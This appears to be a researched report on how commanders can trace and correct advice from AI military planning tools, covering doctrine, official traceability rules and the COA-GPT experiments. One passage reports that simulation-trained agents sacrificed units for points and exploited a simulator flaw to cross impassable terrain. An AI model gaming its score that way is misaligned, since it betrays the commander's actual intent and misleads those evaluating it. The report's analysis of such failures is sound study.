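# Black-box risk in military AI planning tools: how commanders can trace, see and correct machine advice

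## How military staffs plan, and where AI tools become hard to see into

An AI planning tool is software that drafts, compares or recommends military plans or targets for a human to decide on. Computers have supported such decisions since the 1970s. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the early systems relied on elaborate decision trees, which a patient user could in principle follow. Newer tools learn their behaviour from large amounts of data. They work faster and handle messier material, but an officer often cannot tell how the software got from the maps and reports to its recommendation. A system is usually called a black box when its users can see the output but cannot follow how it was produced.

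A commander may act on machine advice with a fault that nobody in the headquarters could see, or reject good advice because nobody could vouch for it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Major Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025), an Italian infantry officer, proposed letting commanders trace the logic and assumptions behind the advice, showing them how the tool reached it, and using experience from the field to retrain the tool. Judging that proposal requires knowing how a staff plans without such tools.

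### A river crossing, planned by hand

The US Army plans through the military decision-making process, which has seven steps, from receiving a mission to writing orders. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) explains it for junior leaders. Harrell's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations, still treats it as the main planning method for division staffs.

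Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to cross a river by dawn so that a second brigade can pass through and attack the town beyond. A road bridge stands in the north of the sector. The river bends and slows in the south, where boats could cross.

The staff begins with mission analysis. It identifies the tasks that the division's order states and those it only implies, such as holding the far bank until the second brigade arrives, and it studies the ground and the enemy. The commander then issues an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions for success. Here, success might mean that by six o'clock the brigade holds the far bank to a depth of three kilometres and the bridge can still carry traffic. Every later step must serve this intent, so a plan that gets the brigade across by dawn but wrecks the bridge has failed.

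At the same stage, the staff makes planning assumptions, which are things it does not know to be true but treats as true so that planning can continue. The Center for Army Lessons Learned says an assumption must be likely, and planning must be impossible without it. The Marine Corps Association's planning card, *Marine Corps Planning Web*, adds that an assumption must not assume away something the enemy is able to do. The brigade's staff writes down three assumptions: the bridge will bear a tank, the river will not rise overnight, and the enemy's tank reserve needs three hours to reach the bank. With these written down, the staff can send engineers to inspect the bridge and can prepare a fallback in case it is weak. The handbook warns that "an unstated assumption may prove more dangerous than a stated assumption proven wrong", because nobody checks an assumption that isn't written down.

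Next the staff develops three courses of action, or candidate plans for the mission. Each sets out which units do what, where, when and in what order. In the first, the tanks go straight over the bridge. In the second, everyone crosses at the bend in boats and rafts. In the third, infantry crosses at the bend during a noisy feint at the bridge, and the tanks cross the bridge once the infantry has cleared the far end.

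Staff officers then war-game each plan in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The operations officer plays the brigade, the executive officer referees, and the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. A staff short of time can limit the game to one critical area, such as a river crossing site, which is one of the handbook's examples. In this game, the intelligence officer moves the tank reserve at the first sound of engines, along a forest track that nobody had considered, and it reaches the bank in ninety minutes. The three-hour assumption no longer holds, so the staff drops the first plan. It records the moves and the weaknesses they exposed, compares the two remaining plans against criteria it set during mission analysis, and recommends one. The commander approves it, changes it or tells the staff to start again.

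Challenging assumptions is thus the job of the commander at each briefing, the whole staff when it reviews the list before the war game, and above all the officer who plays the enemy. Some headquarters also have a red team, a group trained to attack its own side's reasoning, but a brigade probably has none. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, found only 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve in September 2024, three years after the Army stopped funding its red-team school.

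Practice falls short of the handbook in other ways. Harrell reports that observers at division exercises see staffs go from drafting a plan to picking targets without war-gaming it. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, describes staffs that habitually produce the one plan their commander has directed "with two throwaways", which makes the comparison a formality. AI tools that are hard to question are therefore replacing a process that staffs often don't examine closely anyway. But a hand-made plan still has the advantage that the officer who wrote down "three hours" is in the room, so the commander can ask where the figure came from.

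### Which steps the tools take over

There are now AI tools for every step before the decision. They sort incoming intelligence during mission analysis, draft courses of action, simulate them and score the results. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) outlines a single system to support the whole sequence. The change of scale is greatest in drafting. Gallitelli notes that a human staff usually has time to weigh two or three courses of action. COA-GPT, an experimental US Army program, can produce dozens from the same starting position.

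Three kinds of tool do this work, and they are opaque in different ways. A language model drafts plans as text, generating each piece from the prompt and the text it has already produced. The prompt can include the division's order, a description of the map and passages of doctrine. The model will also give reasons on request, in fluent staff prose, but those reasons may have played no part in producing the plan.

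Optimisers and game-playing agents search for a plan. An optimiser looks for the plan with the highest score on a measure such as ground taken minus vehicles lost, within limits its designers set. A game-playing agent fights the same simulated battle repeatedly and adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. A staff with access to either kind of software can read the scoring rule, which a language model does not offer. But the staff may still not learn why the agent starts the boats at ten past three, because that choice came from a vast number of trial moves.

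Data platforms that rank targets combine satellite pictures, radar tracks, intercepted messages and other feeds, pick out vehicles or positions, and put them in order for attack. In the river example, they would produce a list of suspected enemy positions on the far bank. The Maven Smart System is the best-known American case. It also shows that one system can combine different kinds of tools, since Park and colleagues describe it as using the language model Claude.

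Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that debate about "AI" in general hides this. The same is true of criticisms about opacity. Some planning software is hardly opaque. Park and colleagues observe that a program that applies written doctrinal rules is easy to inspect, and they worry instead about the interpretability of systems that learn the whole path from raw data to output.

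### Four sources of opacity

Suppose a tool drafts a plan for the crossing that sends the tanks over the bridge at half past four, and the commander asks why the tool chose the bridge. Four separate problems can prevent an answer.

One is the model's learned parameters, the numbers, adjusted in training, that turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and no single one stands for the bridge or the tanks. They are hard to interpret because there are so many and they act on one another. Gallitelli traces the black-box problem to nonlinearity, meaning that the output does not rise or fall in simple proportion to the inputs, but that is only part of the problem, since an engineer can read a short nonlinear formula without trouble.

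Records of the data's history may be missing. Suppose the tool took the bridge's seventy-tonne limit from a survey engineers made before last spring's flood. The model handled the figure correctly, but the figure is out of date. To catch this, the staff needs a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from, how old it is and what anyone has done to it since.

Secrecy is a third obstacle. The vendor may refuse to disclose what it trained the model on or how well it did in tests, and a government may classify the rest. This affects outside researchers most. Wood and colleagues had to infer how some systems work from public information, and they complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of the software company Palantir without scrutiny. Park and colleagues likewise found few public evaluations of systems that automate planning from end to end. Even a brigade commander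 with every clearance may be unable to see this information if the contract doesn't give the army the right to inspect it.

The last obstacle is that the tool can produce more courses of action than the staff has time to examine. If it produces thirty at nine in the evening, and the staff needs an hour to war-game each one at the crossing site, the staff can get through nine by six in the morning, assuming nobody sleeps or has to write the orders. The other twenty-one would go unexamined even if all thirty were easy to understand.

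An explanation here means the information a user receives about why a system produced a particular output. It can help with the learned parameters only if it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually determined the output and not just a plausible reason. For example, the text beside the plan may give speed as the reason for choosing the bridge. If the staff then tells the tool that the bend is just as fast and the tool still picks the bridge, speed was probably not the deciding factor.

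An explanation of the model helps much less with the other obstacles. If it were faithful, engineers could see from it that the seventy-tonne limit decided the plan, and so where to look, but not that the survey predates the flood. An explanation also doesn't remove contractual limits on inspecting the tool. It is worth testing a closed tool by lowering the load limit and seeing whether the plan changes, but the test will not show what the vendor trained the tool on or whether last week's update altered it. If the tool explained each of its thirty plans, the staff would have thirty explanations to read as well. They could ask for fewer plans or use software to filter them, but they would then need to check the filter too.

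Traceability is therefore a broader requirement than explanation. It means being able to follow a recommendation back to the data, assumptions, model version and human choices that produced it. A tool with unreadable parameters could still be largely traceable if the records around the model were complete.

### Gallitelli's three demands

All this should help commanders judge when to follow a tool's advice. Gallitelli warns that opacity can produce both misplaced trust and unwarranted scepticism. Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is excessive trust in the tool, and it takes two forms. A commander may follow wrong advice and send tanks onto a weak bridge, or a staff may leave the forest track unwatched because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of correct advice, as when a commander who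 received bad advice from the tool last month refuses to use the bend, although it is the better site. A warning that makes officers suspicious of everything will reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so an experiment that measures only one of them cannot show that a display improved judgement.

Gallitelli makes three demands of the tools in only a few sentences, under the heading of materiel, in a long list of changes to doctrine, training and organisation. Commanders should be able to trace the logic and assumptions behind a tool's output and enter corrections. The interface should show visually how the system arrived at its recommendation. The system should also continually collect feedback from the field to train later versions. The passage cites one source, a 2020 US Army news item about combat vehicles, before turning to research on displays and explanation. In the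 same article, Gallitelli also wants officers who know how the tools work and are ready to overrule them, so the three demands are not presented as sufficient.

Each demand depends on something that could turn out to be false. Staff can trace a tool's "logic and assumptions" only if it has assumptions in their sense, which are listed statements that someone can check. A language model may plan to move tanks over a bridge without ever writing that the bridge will hold. If it does write this when asked, the statement may have played no part in the plan. The demand for visualisation depends on officers making better decisions when they see more, and their liking the display is not evidence that they do.

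The term "feedback" covers several kinds of correction, some much harder than others. A user can correct the load limit in the database, which fixes the data, or tell the tool to avoid the bridge, which fixes tonight's plan. Retraining uses new data to change the learned parameters of a model already in use, and someone must first decide what the night's events show about the plan. If the crossing fails, the cause may be the plan, a late engineer company or rain upstream. The brigade also crosses only once, using one plan, so the record it sends back doesn't show how the other twenty-nine plans would have done.

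## Why commanders are asked to trace AI advice: the official rules and the dispute over them

Gallitelli wanted commanders to be able to trace machine advice. NATO, the US Defense Department and the British Ministry of Defence had already adopted rules on the subject between 2020 and 2024. These rules require less of a tool than Gallitelli does, and they place their strictest duties on developers rather than on the officers who receive the advice.

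### Who has to understand what

NATO's rule is the vaguest. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including "explainability and traceability", and it kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. This principle commits members to AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, with review procedures and checks at NATO or national level, but it does not specify who should be able to understand the AI.

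That gap matters because several groups handle the same tool. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, distinguish the developers who build a system, the users who act on its output, and the integrators who fit it into an organisation's existing systems and procedures. They argue that NATO can't meet its principles if it treats these groups as one. In the river crossing, for instance, the tool might count crossing time from the first boat while the staff counts it from the last. The integrator has to catch the mismatch, because the developer doesn't know how the staff counts and the staff doesn't know how the tool does.

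The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, taking them almost unchanged from an advisory board, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. One is that AI should be "traceable", which *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (Associated Press, 2020) summarised as requiring that people be able to trace and test the decisions of automated systems. The full principle calls for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, and for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A commander may count as relevant personnel, but it is mostly engineers who write and read audit documents.

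Britain has the most detailed rule, Joint Service Publication 936. Its first part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), expressly covers software that develops courses of action. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Developers must record the provenance of data from its collection until the AI takes it in. They must also supply each model with information that lets others judge the risk of using it, which should include the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

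The wording is softer for operators and commanders. Project teams must identify every group that deals with the tool and how much each needs to understand. When a tool advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of the same information and where those sources came from, so that people can see how much influence the tool has. Training should help users calibrate their trust in the tool. For high-risk products, whoever owns the risk of a decision should have access to information on how developers built and tested the AI.

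The ministry also admits that tracing has limits. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it. They often can't do this with machine learning, because the system learned the detailed steps from data. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in terms a person can understand. It concludes that performance is what matters, so testing is critical. A project that can't comply with a requirement may depart from it after assessing the risk.

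### What is still in force in late 2026

The British directive still appears to be in force. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence called it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely, and the law firm Burges Salmon says the ministry's Defence AI Centre has based a handbook for practitioners on it. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

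The American position is less settled. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists obstacles in testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and it creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's AI office must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. A passage on "responsible AI" covers ideological tuning and vendors' limits on military use but does not mention tracing or explanation. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

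The strategy neither repeals nor names the 2020 principles. A Department of Defense instruction on the use of AI in public affairs still cites them, along with a 2025 Trump executive order. But they have little force. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools for finding targets and for tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors measured the projects against six tenets from 2021 that grew out of the earlier principles. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.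 Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction.

A firmer duty took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that requires software teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test their code. Traceability is one of its stated purposes. The duty falls on developers and covers AI that helps to write software, not AI that advises a headquarters.

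### Four reasons for tracing advice

The case for letting commanders trace advice combines several claims, and each would require the tool to supply something different.

Tracing could expose a false assumption before anyone acts on it. Suppose a tool's plan for a river crossing works only if the enemy's tank reserve needs three hours to reach the bank. An intelligence officer who sees that figure can object to it. The staff therefore needs a list of what the plan depends on, with a record of where each item came from.

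A faithful explanation could also help the staff adapt the plan. Suppose the tool's plan has the infantry crossing by four o'clock, and the brigade's engineers are running late. If the tool chose four because fog usually lifts then, a forecast of fog until sunrise allows the brigade to wait, but if it chose four because the second brigade needs the road at five, the brigade can't wait. The staff needs the explanation to know which reason applied, because a list of inputs won't show it.

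Another argument for tracing AI advice is legal. Commanders must keep civilian casualties as low as is feasible, whatever technology they use. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report on the war with Iran, Lyngaas found that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process commanders may use AI. They are still legally responsible for the result. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that after a mistaken strike, such as the one on a school in Minab in February 2026, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. To answer, commanders or their advisers have to know where the intelligence came from.

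Finally, seeing the reasons behind advice might improve officers' calibration. This prediction about human behaviour could be wrong even if the explanations are accurate.

### The case for testing instead

Commanders have always acted on advice from sources they couldn't inspect. A colonel can't examine a veteran sergeant's instinct to distrust a treeline, and few colonels could explain how a radar tells an aircraft from a flock of birds. They trust the sergeant because of years of sound judgement, and the radar because engineers tested it and its operators know when it fails. The same kind of trust might be enough for a planning tool if tests show that it works within stated limits and its users have trained with it.

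*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) develops this view, focusing mainly on autonomous weapons. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design a system and to those who repair it after a mistake, but argues that the people who use it in combat need to predict what it will do. Wood compares them to the handler of a combat dog, who can't know what the dog is thinking but has learned from years of training with it when it will behave and when it won't. The handler might predict the dog's next move better than an animal psychologist who can better explain its drives.

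Wood also argues that explanations can do harm. In one example, an image classifier had to identify a picture of a dog, and researchers made heat maps of the points that counted as evidence for two answers, a Siberian husky and a transverse flute. The two maps looked almost the same, so an officer shown either one would have learned little about whether the answer was right. A short explanation may omit the factor that matters, while a full one takes longer to read than combat allows. Wood worries more that commanders will assume anybody can operate an explainable system and will stop insisting on users who know it well.

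In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood argues that making the ship's combat system fully transparent would not have prevented this, because the failures lay in how the crew worked with the system and how units communicated with one another.

The practical advice from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points the same way. In a report on AI for military decisions, it recommends that commanders:

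- set the time, place and circumstances in which their units may use a tool;
- train operators, and require those involved in lethal operations to pass an exam;
- recertify units regularly and share performance data with testers;
- appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit, much as units have safety officers;
- document the tool's flaws and users' mistakes.

These measures would limit the damage from an opaque tool even if nobody ever learned to interpret its parameters, because none of them depends on explaining a particular recommendation.

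### How the four reasons hold up

The claim about calibration is weakened most. If a tool picks a workable crossing site nine times in ten, a commander can judge how far to trust it more directly from that figure than from a paragraph of reasons. Wood's heat maps show why a reassuring explanation might even make calibration worse. Only experiments can establish whether explanations reduce automation bias.

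*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that, apart from models based on physics, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated. Testers can check a ballistics model against where shells land, but they have no similar supply of clear results for a model of how an enemy brigade will respond to a feint. Results from one place also may not apply in another. In the paper's example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

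The American strategy makes a test record even harder to build. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and has made this a primary criterion for buying them. A test record applies to only one version of a model, as does a user's experience of how it behaves. Users who rely on that experience, like Wood's dog handler, would have to start again every few months. Testing can replace explanation only if the armed forces allow enough time for it.

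A narrower version of the legal claim still holds. Corn's test is whether the commander's reliance on the tool was reasonable, and a commander can meet it without following a calculation through billions of parameters. It would help the commander to know what the sources were, how old they were, and whether anyone had tested the tool on this kind of task. Investigators would need more, since they have to reconstruct what happened. Even Wood argues that explanations are most useful to people looking for the cause of a mistake, which supports tracing in this case. The law therefore gives armies a strong reason to keep provenance records and logs, but less reason to put an explanation on the commander's screen.

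Testing does least to answer the claim about false assumptions. A success rate is measured across many plans, so it doesn't show whether the one plan the brigade will use to cross the river rests on a false assumption. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. The prophecy was accurate, so a better record of accuracy would not have saved him, but asking which empire the oracle meant might have.

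A defender of testing could reply that war games find such faults without anyone looking inside the tool. A war game showed the brigade's staff that the tank reserve could arrive in ninety minutes. This works for plans the staff has time to play through. For the rest, a dated list of what each plan depends on would let an officer spot the three-hour figure in a minute or two, as long as the plan really depends on the items listed.

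The claim about adapting plans is partly right. With a working connection, the staff can enter the new fog forecast and run the tool again. But the second run may produce a quite different plan when half the infantry is already in the boats, and a company commander on the far bank may have no connection. The staff could protect itself by rejecting any part of a plan that it can't justify with its own military reasoning. It would then lose the good ideas that only the tool had found, which are part of the reason to use one.

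### Pfaff's proposal to judge people and machine together

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that past reliability is a weak basis for trusting AI-generated plans and forecasts, because staffs rarely get the quick, repeated feedback that a dog handler gets from watching a dog work. Even a known outcome can mislead, since the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data may succeed. Trusting advice because it matches an officer's experience is no safer, since it can reinforce the officer's biases.

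Pfaff proposes assessing the people, software, data and procedures as one system, using three measures of how well that system fits the environment it fights in. Representational fit is how much the system makes the battlefield easier to understand. Inferential fit is how well it helps people form and test plausible explanations when information is incomplete. Adaptive fit is whether decisions improve as feedback comes in.

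The monograph opens with an example that can illustrate representation, inference and adaptation. A model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. Soldiers who might have dismissed the pattern as noise now notice it, which is a gain in representation. They suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences, and search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. People and software share this work of inference. The system adapts as reports arrive and the model revises its assessment of what the enemy intends.

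On this approach, a headquarters could do well with a model nobody can fully explain if its officers can see how uncertain the output is and have ways to challenge it. Even with a highly accurate model, it could do badly if nobody questions the output. This approach fits the Vincennes case better than testing the ship's combat system alone would.

Adaptive fit is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to judge whether decisions have improved. Pfaff's objection to track records applies here too, since a run of victories doesn't prove that the headquarters is learning. Exercises can partly address this problem. An umpire could plant a false bridge limit in the data and record whether the staff finds it, or change the weather at midnight and time how long the staff takes to produce a workable new plan.

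## COA-GPT, a language model that drafts plans

An exercise like that needs a tool whose inputs the staff can read. COA-GPT is a good candidate because its developers have published the instructions they gave the model, the format of its answers and the rule they used to score its plans. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it at the US Army Research Laboratory around GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial language model from OpenAI. They put the mission and some doctrine into the prompt, where anyone can read them, instead of retraining the model for military work.

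### From the prompt to a set of orders

The researchers begin the prompt with standing instructions, which tell the model that it assists military commanders, that it will receive a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of forces, and that it must give every friendly unit an order. The model can give only two kinds of order: move to a point on the map and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.

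The prompt then gives three short passages of doctrine, which list six forms of manoeuvre, such as the frontal attack and the envelopment, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, without defining them. If the model can plan an envelopment, it learned how from its original training data, which OpenAI has not published. So a commander could read all the doctrine in the prompt and still not know which doctrine shaped the plan.

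The rest of the prompt describes the battle. In the test mission, called TigerClaw, a task force must cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The prompt gives the coordinates of four bridges and the type and exact position of sixteen friendly and seventeen enemy units. Another version of the system uses a model that can process images, and its prompt also includes a satellite picture with the forces marked on it. Staff can add their own planning assumptions.

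All these inputs can be traced, which helps people find and correct mistakes in them. The sample answer in the published prompt includes a "move_unit" order, which isn't one of the two permitted kinds, and another order that gives an aviation unit an infantry unit's identification number. These errors may have had no effect, but a careful reader can find them in a few minutes and an engineer can correct them.

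The model replies with a short overview, a name for the plan and a list of orders, in a structured format that software can pass to the simulator. The system also draws the orders on a map, with blue arrows for movements and red arrows for attacks. The overview has to explain why the plan is feasible, why its cost and risk are acceptable, why it suits the mission and how it differs from other plans. Staff can supply their own assumptions, but the reply format has no field for them, so the model doesn't have to list what its plan depends on.

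A commander can see from this output which unit goes to which bridge, but not why the model chose that bridge. The overview may give a reason, and because it comes before the orders, that reason could have influenced them. Only separate tests can show whether it did.

### Revising the plan

A commander revises a plan by typing a comment, and the model writes a new version. For consistency, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments on every plan. They first asked for both friendly aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation directly. They then asked for the scout unit alone to control one of the bridges, and for the other ground units to split into two groups and head for the enemy's two artillery units. In the example they published, the model followed both comments.

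The staff can trace this step well because they can keep the comments and every version of the plan. They should compare all the orders across versions, since the model may also change parts the commander was happy with. The comments correct only the current plan, so the model could make the same mistake in the next mission.

The experiment reveals less about whether commanders can find mistakes, because the researchers wrote the comments themselves and knew how the enemy would deploy. They showed that the model can apply a good correction, but not that an officer looking at the arrows would have noticed that the aircraft had the wrong target.

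### How the plans did in StarCraft II

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) explains how the laboratory adapted the game. Its researchers redrew the map to resemble the real area and turned the fictional units into rough equivalents of military ones. They had to estimate how much damage each unit could do and withstand, and chose values that would make the fight challenging for both sides.

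In COA-GPT's plans, each unit gets one order at the start and follows it until the battle ends. The enemy doesn't adapt its plan either. It takes up fixed positions at three crossings and fires at whatever comes into range, while its aviation unit flies a fixed patrol.

A plan earns 10 points for each friendly unit that crosses a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It loses 10 points for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each retreat back over a bridge. Gallitelli describes the rule more loosely, with points for seizing key terrain instead of crossing bridges. The scoring is easy to follow, but it can't explain the model's choices, because the researchers left the rule out of the prompt and used it only to grade finished plans.

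The COA-GPT researchers compared its results with those of four game-playing agents trained on the same mission in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022). Each agent trained on about 112,000 simulated battles and could give new orders throughout a battle. Two always trained from the start of the battle. The other two followed a curriculum based on one battle played by a human, training on the final moments first and then starting earlier as their scores approached the human's. Within each pair, one agent received an image of the battlefield and the other received only a list of numbers.

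The table shows the average casualties that Waytowich and colleagues reported. The last column applies the scoring rule to these losses, leaving out bridge crossings and retreats.

| Commander | Friendly units lost | Enemy units destroyed | Points from losses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Agent with curriculum, image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |
| Agent with curriculum, numbers | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24.2 |
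| Agent without curriculum, image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |
| Agent without curriculum, numbers | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11.1 |

Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times, for a total of 50 battles per version. Even without comments, the text-only version had a higher average score than all four agents. The version with the satellite picture roughly matched the earlier methods at first and overtook them after the comments. COA-GPT also wrote each plan in seconds and needed no practice battles. But it lost more friendly units than the agents did, even after both comments, while destroying about as many enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that it lost more because it couldn't change its orders during the battle.

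COA-GPT outscored the best agent while losing more units and destroying about as many, so the difference must come from bridge crossings and retreats, provided both studies counted these events in the same way. Under this rule, a unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed earns 10 points and loses 10. A plan can therefore score well by pushing the whole force over the river and losing most of it. Such a plan would fail a commander who has to hold the far bank until a second brigade arrives.

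Goecks and colleagues at the laboratory had already found that agents trained on such scores will sacrifice units to earn more points, and that it is hard to balance a penalty for losses against the other goals. One early agent exploited a flaw in the simulator to drive armoured units across impassable terrain. The researchers say people often discover such tricks only when they examine how an agent behaves after training.

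### Two plans with the same score

Suppose the brigade in the river example scores two plans by this rule. In the bridge plan, nine companies cross, destroy five enemy units and lose two companies, which gives 90 + 50 − 20 = 120 points. In the bend plan, seven companies cross in boats, destroy seven enemy units and also lose two companies, which gives 70 + 70 − 20 = 120 points. The commander sees equal totals and equal friendly losses.

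But the bridge plan assumes that the bridge can hold a tank, and the bend plan assumes that the river won't rise overnight. If the simulated bridge always holds and the simulated river never rises, the simulation can't test either assumption. Running each plan a thousand more times would show how much luck in the fighting affects the result, but not whether the real bridge will hold or the real river will rise.

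The plans' scores differ greatly if their assumptions are false. If the bridge gives way behind the third company, the three companies on the far bank might destroy one enemy unit before the enemy overwhelms them. The bridge plan then scores 30 + 10 − 30 = 10. If the river rises, perhaps five companies still get across, destroy four enemy units and lose three of their own, so the bend plan scores 50 + 40 − 30 = 60. A commander who sees only two scores of 120 can't tell that the bridge plan could fail much worse.

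### Gallitelli's COA-GPT 2.0

Gallitelli objects that COA-GPT's scores rest on the assumption that planners can observe the world perfectly and that every action has a fixed effect. The scores leave out the fog of incomplete and unreliable information and the friction of accidents and delays, both of which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz considered central to war. Gallitelli also criticizes the scores for giving every loss the same value and compares their count of enemy casualties to the body count in Vietnam.

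The criticism applies to the prompt, which gives the model the exact position of every enemy unit. Researchers could withhold some of these positions, because the game has a fog of war setting that hides parts of the map. Goecks and colleagues had turned it on and off in earlier experiments.

They could also test it against a cleverer enemy. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) tested plan-writing methods on 50 invented scenarios. When the enemy could choose the best of eight possible responses, the friendly side's win rate fell from 92% to 82%. A more elaborate method, in which five AI agents proposed plans and revised them after criticism, also won 82% of the time. The benchmark is small and artificial, but it suggests that testing against a scripted enemy can make a plan look better than it is.

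Gallitelli's remedy is a "COA-GPT 2.0" that would attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to each plan. It could draw on three techniques:

- A Bayesian network links uncertain events and gives the probability of each one depending on the others. It could link rain upstream to a rise in the river.
- A Monte Carlo simulation runs a plan many times with randomly drawn conditions, so that the bridge fails in some runs.
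- A partially observable Markov decision process chooses actions when the planner can see only part of the situation, and updates its estimates as reports arrive.

In the river example, suppose the system gives the bridge an 80% chance of holding and the river a 70% chance of staying low. The bridge plan's average score is then 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 10 = 98, with outcomes from 10 to 120. The bend plan's average is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 60 = 102, with outcomes from 60 to 120. The bend plan now has a slightly higher average and a much better worst case. If the display also lists the 80% beside the bridge, the commander can question that figure.

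The remedy wouldn't show whether that figure is reliable. The figure might come from the survey done before the flood, and a confidence range calculated from that survey wouldn't show how old the survey is. If a new inspection puts the chance at 50%, the bridge plan's average falls to 65. The range would also leave out anything that nobody had put into the model, such as the forest track.

It also would not explain why the language model proposed the bridge. The probabilities describe how a finished plan might turn out, whether a person or a program wrote it. A commander could use them to reject the bridge plan without learning whether the model took the bridge's strength into account.

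Gallitelli also wants the system to revise plans during the battle, continuously or through contingency rules that the staff prepares in advance. A rule such as "if the river rises by half a metre, move the boats to the northern site" is easy to trace, because an officer can read it beforehand. Continuous revision would let the system react to more surprises, but the headquarters would need to record every new version and the report that triggered it.

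### Drawing on a shared map

By July 2026 COA-GPT had become a platform for experiments with soldiers. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), it was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July. Leaders at several levels of command could direct it by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team was a major scientific hurdle.

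The interface came from a partnership with Hyssos Tech, whose product Sketch-Thru-Plan turns speech and sketches into task lists and schedules for simulators and command systems. The laboratory does not say whether soldiers used that product at Fort Irwin.

A drawing can make the record of human instructions more precise. The instruction "Cross near the bend" leaves the model to choose a site, whereas an arrow marks one, and the system could store who drew the arrow and when. The commander still can't learn from the arrow why the model then sent the mortars north.

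The laboratory had imagined two-way communication. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional staff sergeant who sketches changes on a board, or highlights part of a plan and says "fix that". Earlier in this imagined career, the sergeant uses tools that explain their risk assessments when asked. The paper also proposes showing commanders success probabilities and estimates of uncertainty, much as Gallitelli did a year later. The July 2026 announcement mentions none of these features except the drawing and reports no results from the exercise.

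The paper says researchers can swap COA-GPT's components without rebuilding the whole system, which makes it easier to replace an ageing language model. It also makes version records more important, because after a change, staff may be unable to reproduce an earlier plan unless they know which model produced it.

### An explanation at each stage

COA-GPT starts from a prompt in which someone has already defined the mission and located the enemy. In April 2026, Park and colleagues proposed a design that includes those steps and uses a method suited to each stage of planning. A language model would extract the tasks from the higher headquarters' order. Simple rules would mark out the area of operations, and other software would build a layered terrain map. Another model would estimate the positions of unseen enemy units from the enemy's doctrine and the terrain. A simulation would then run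 the candidate plans against the enemy's most likely course of action.

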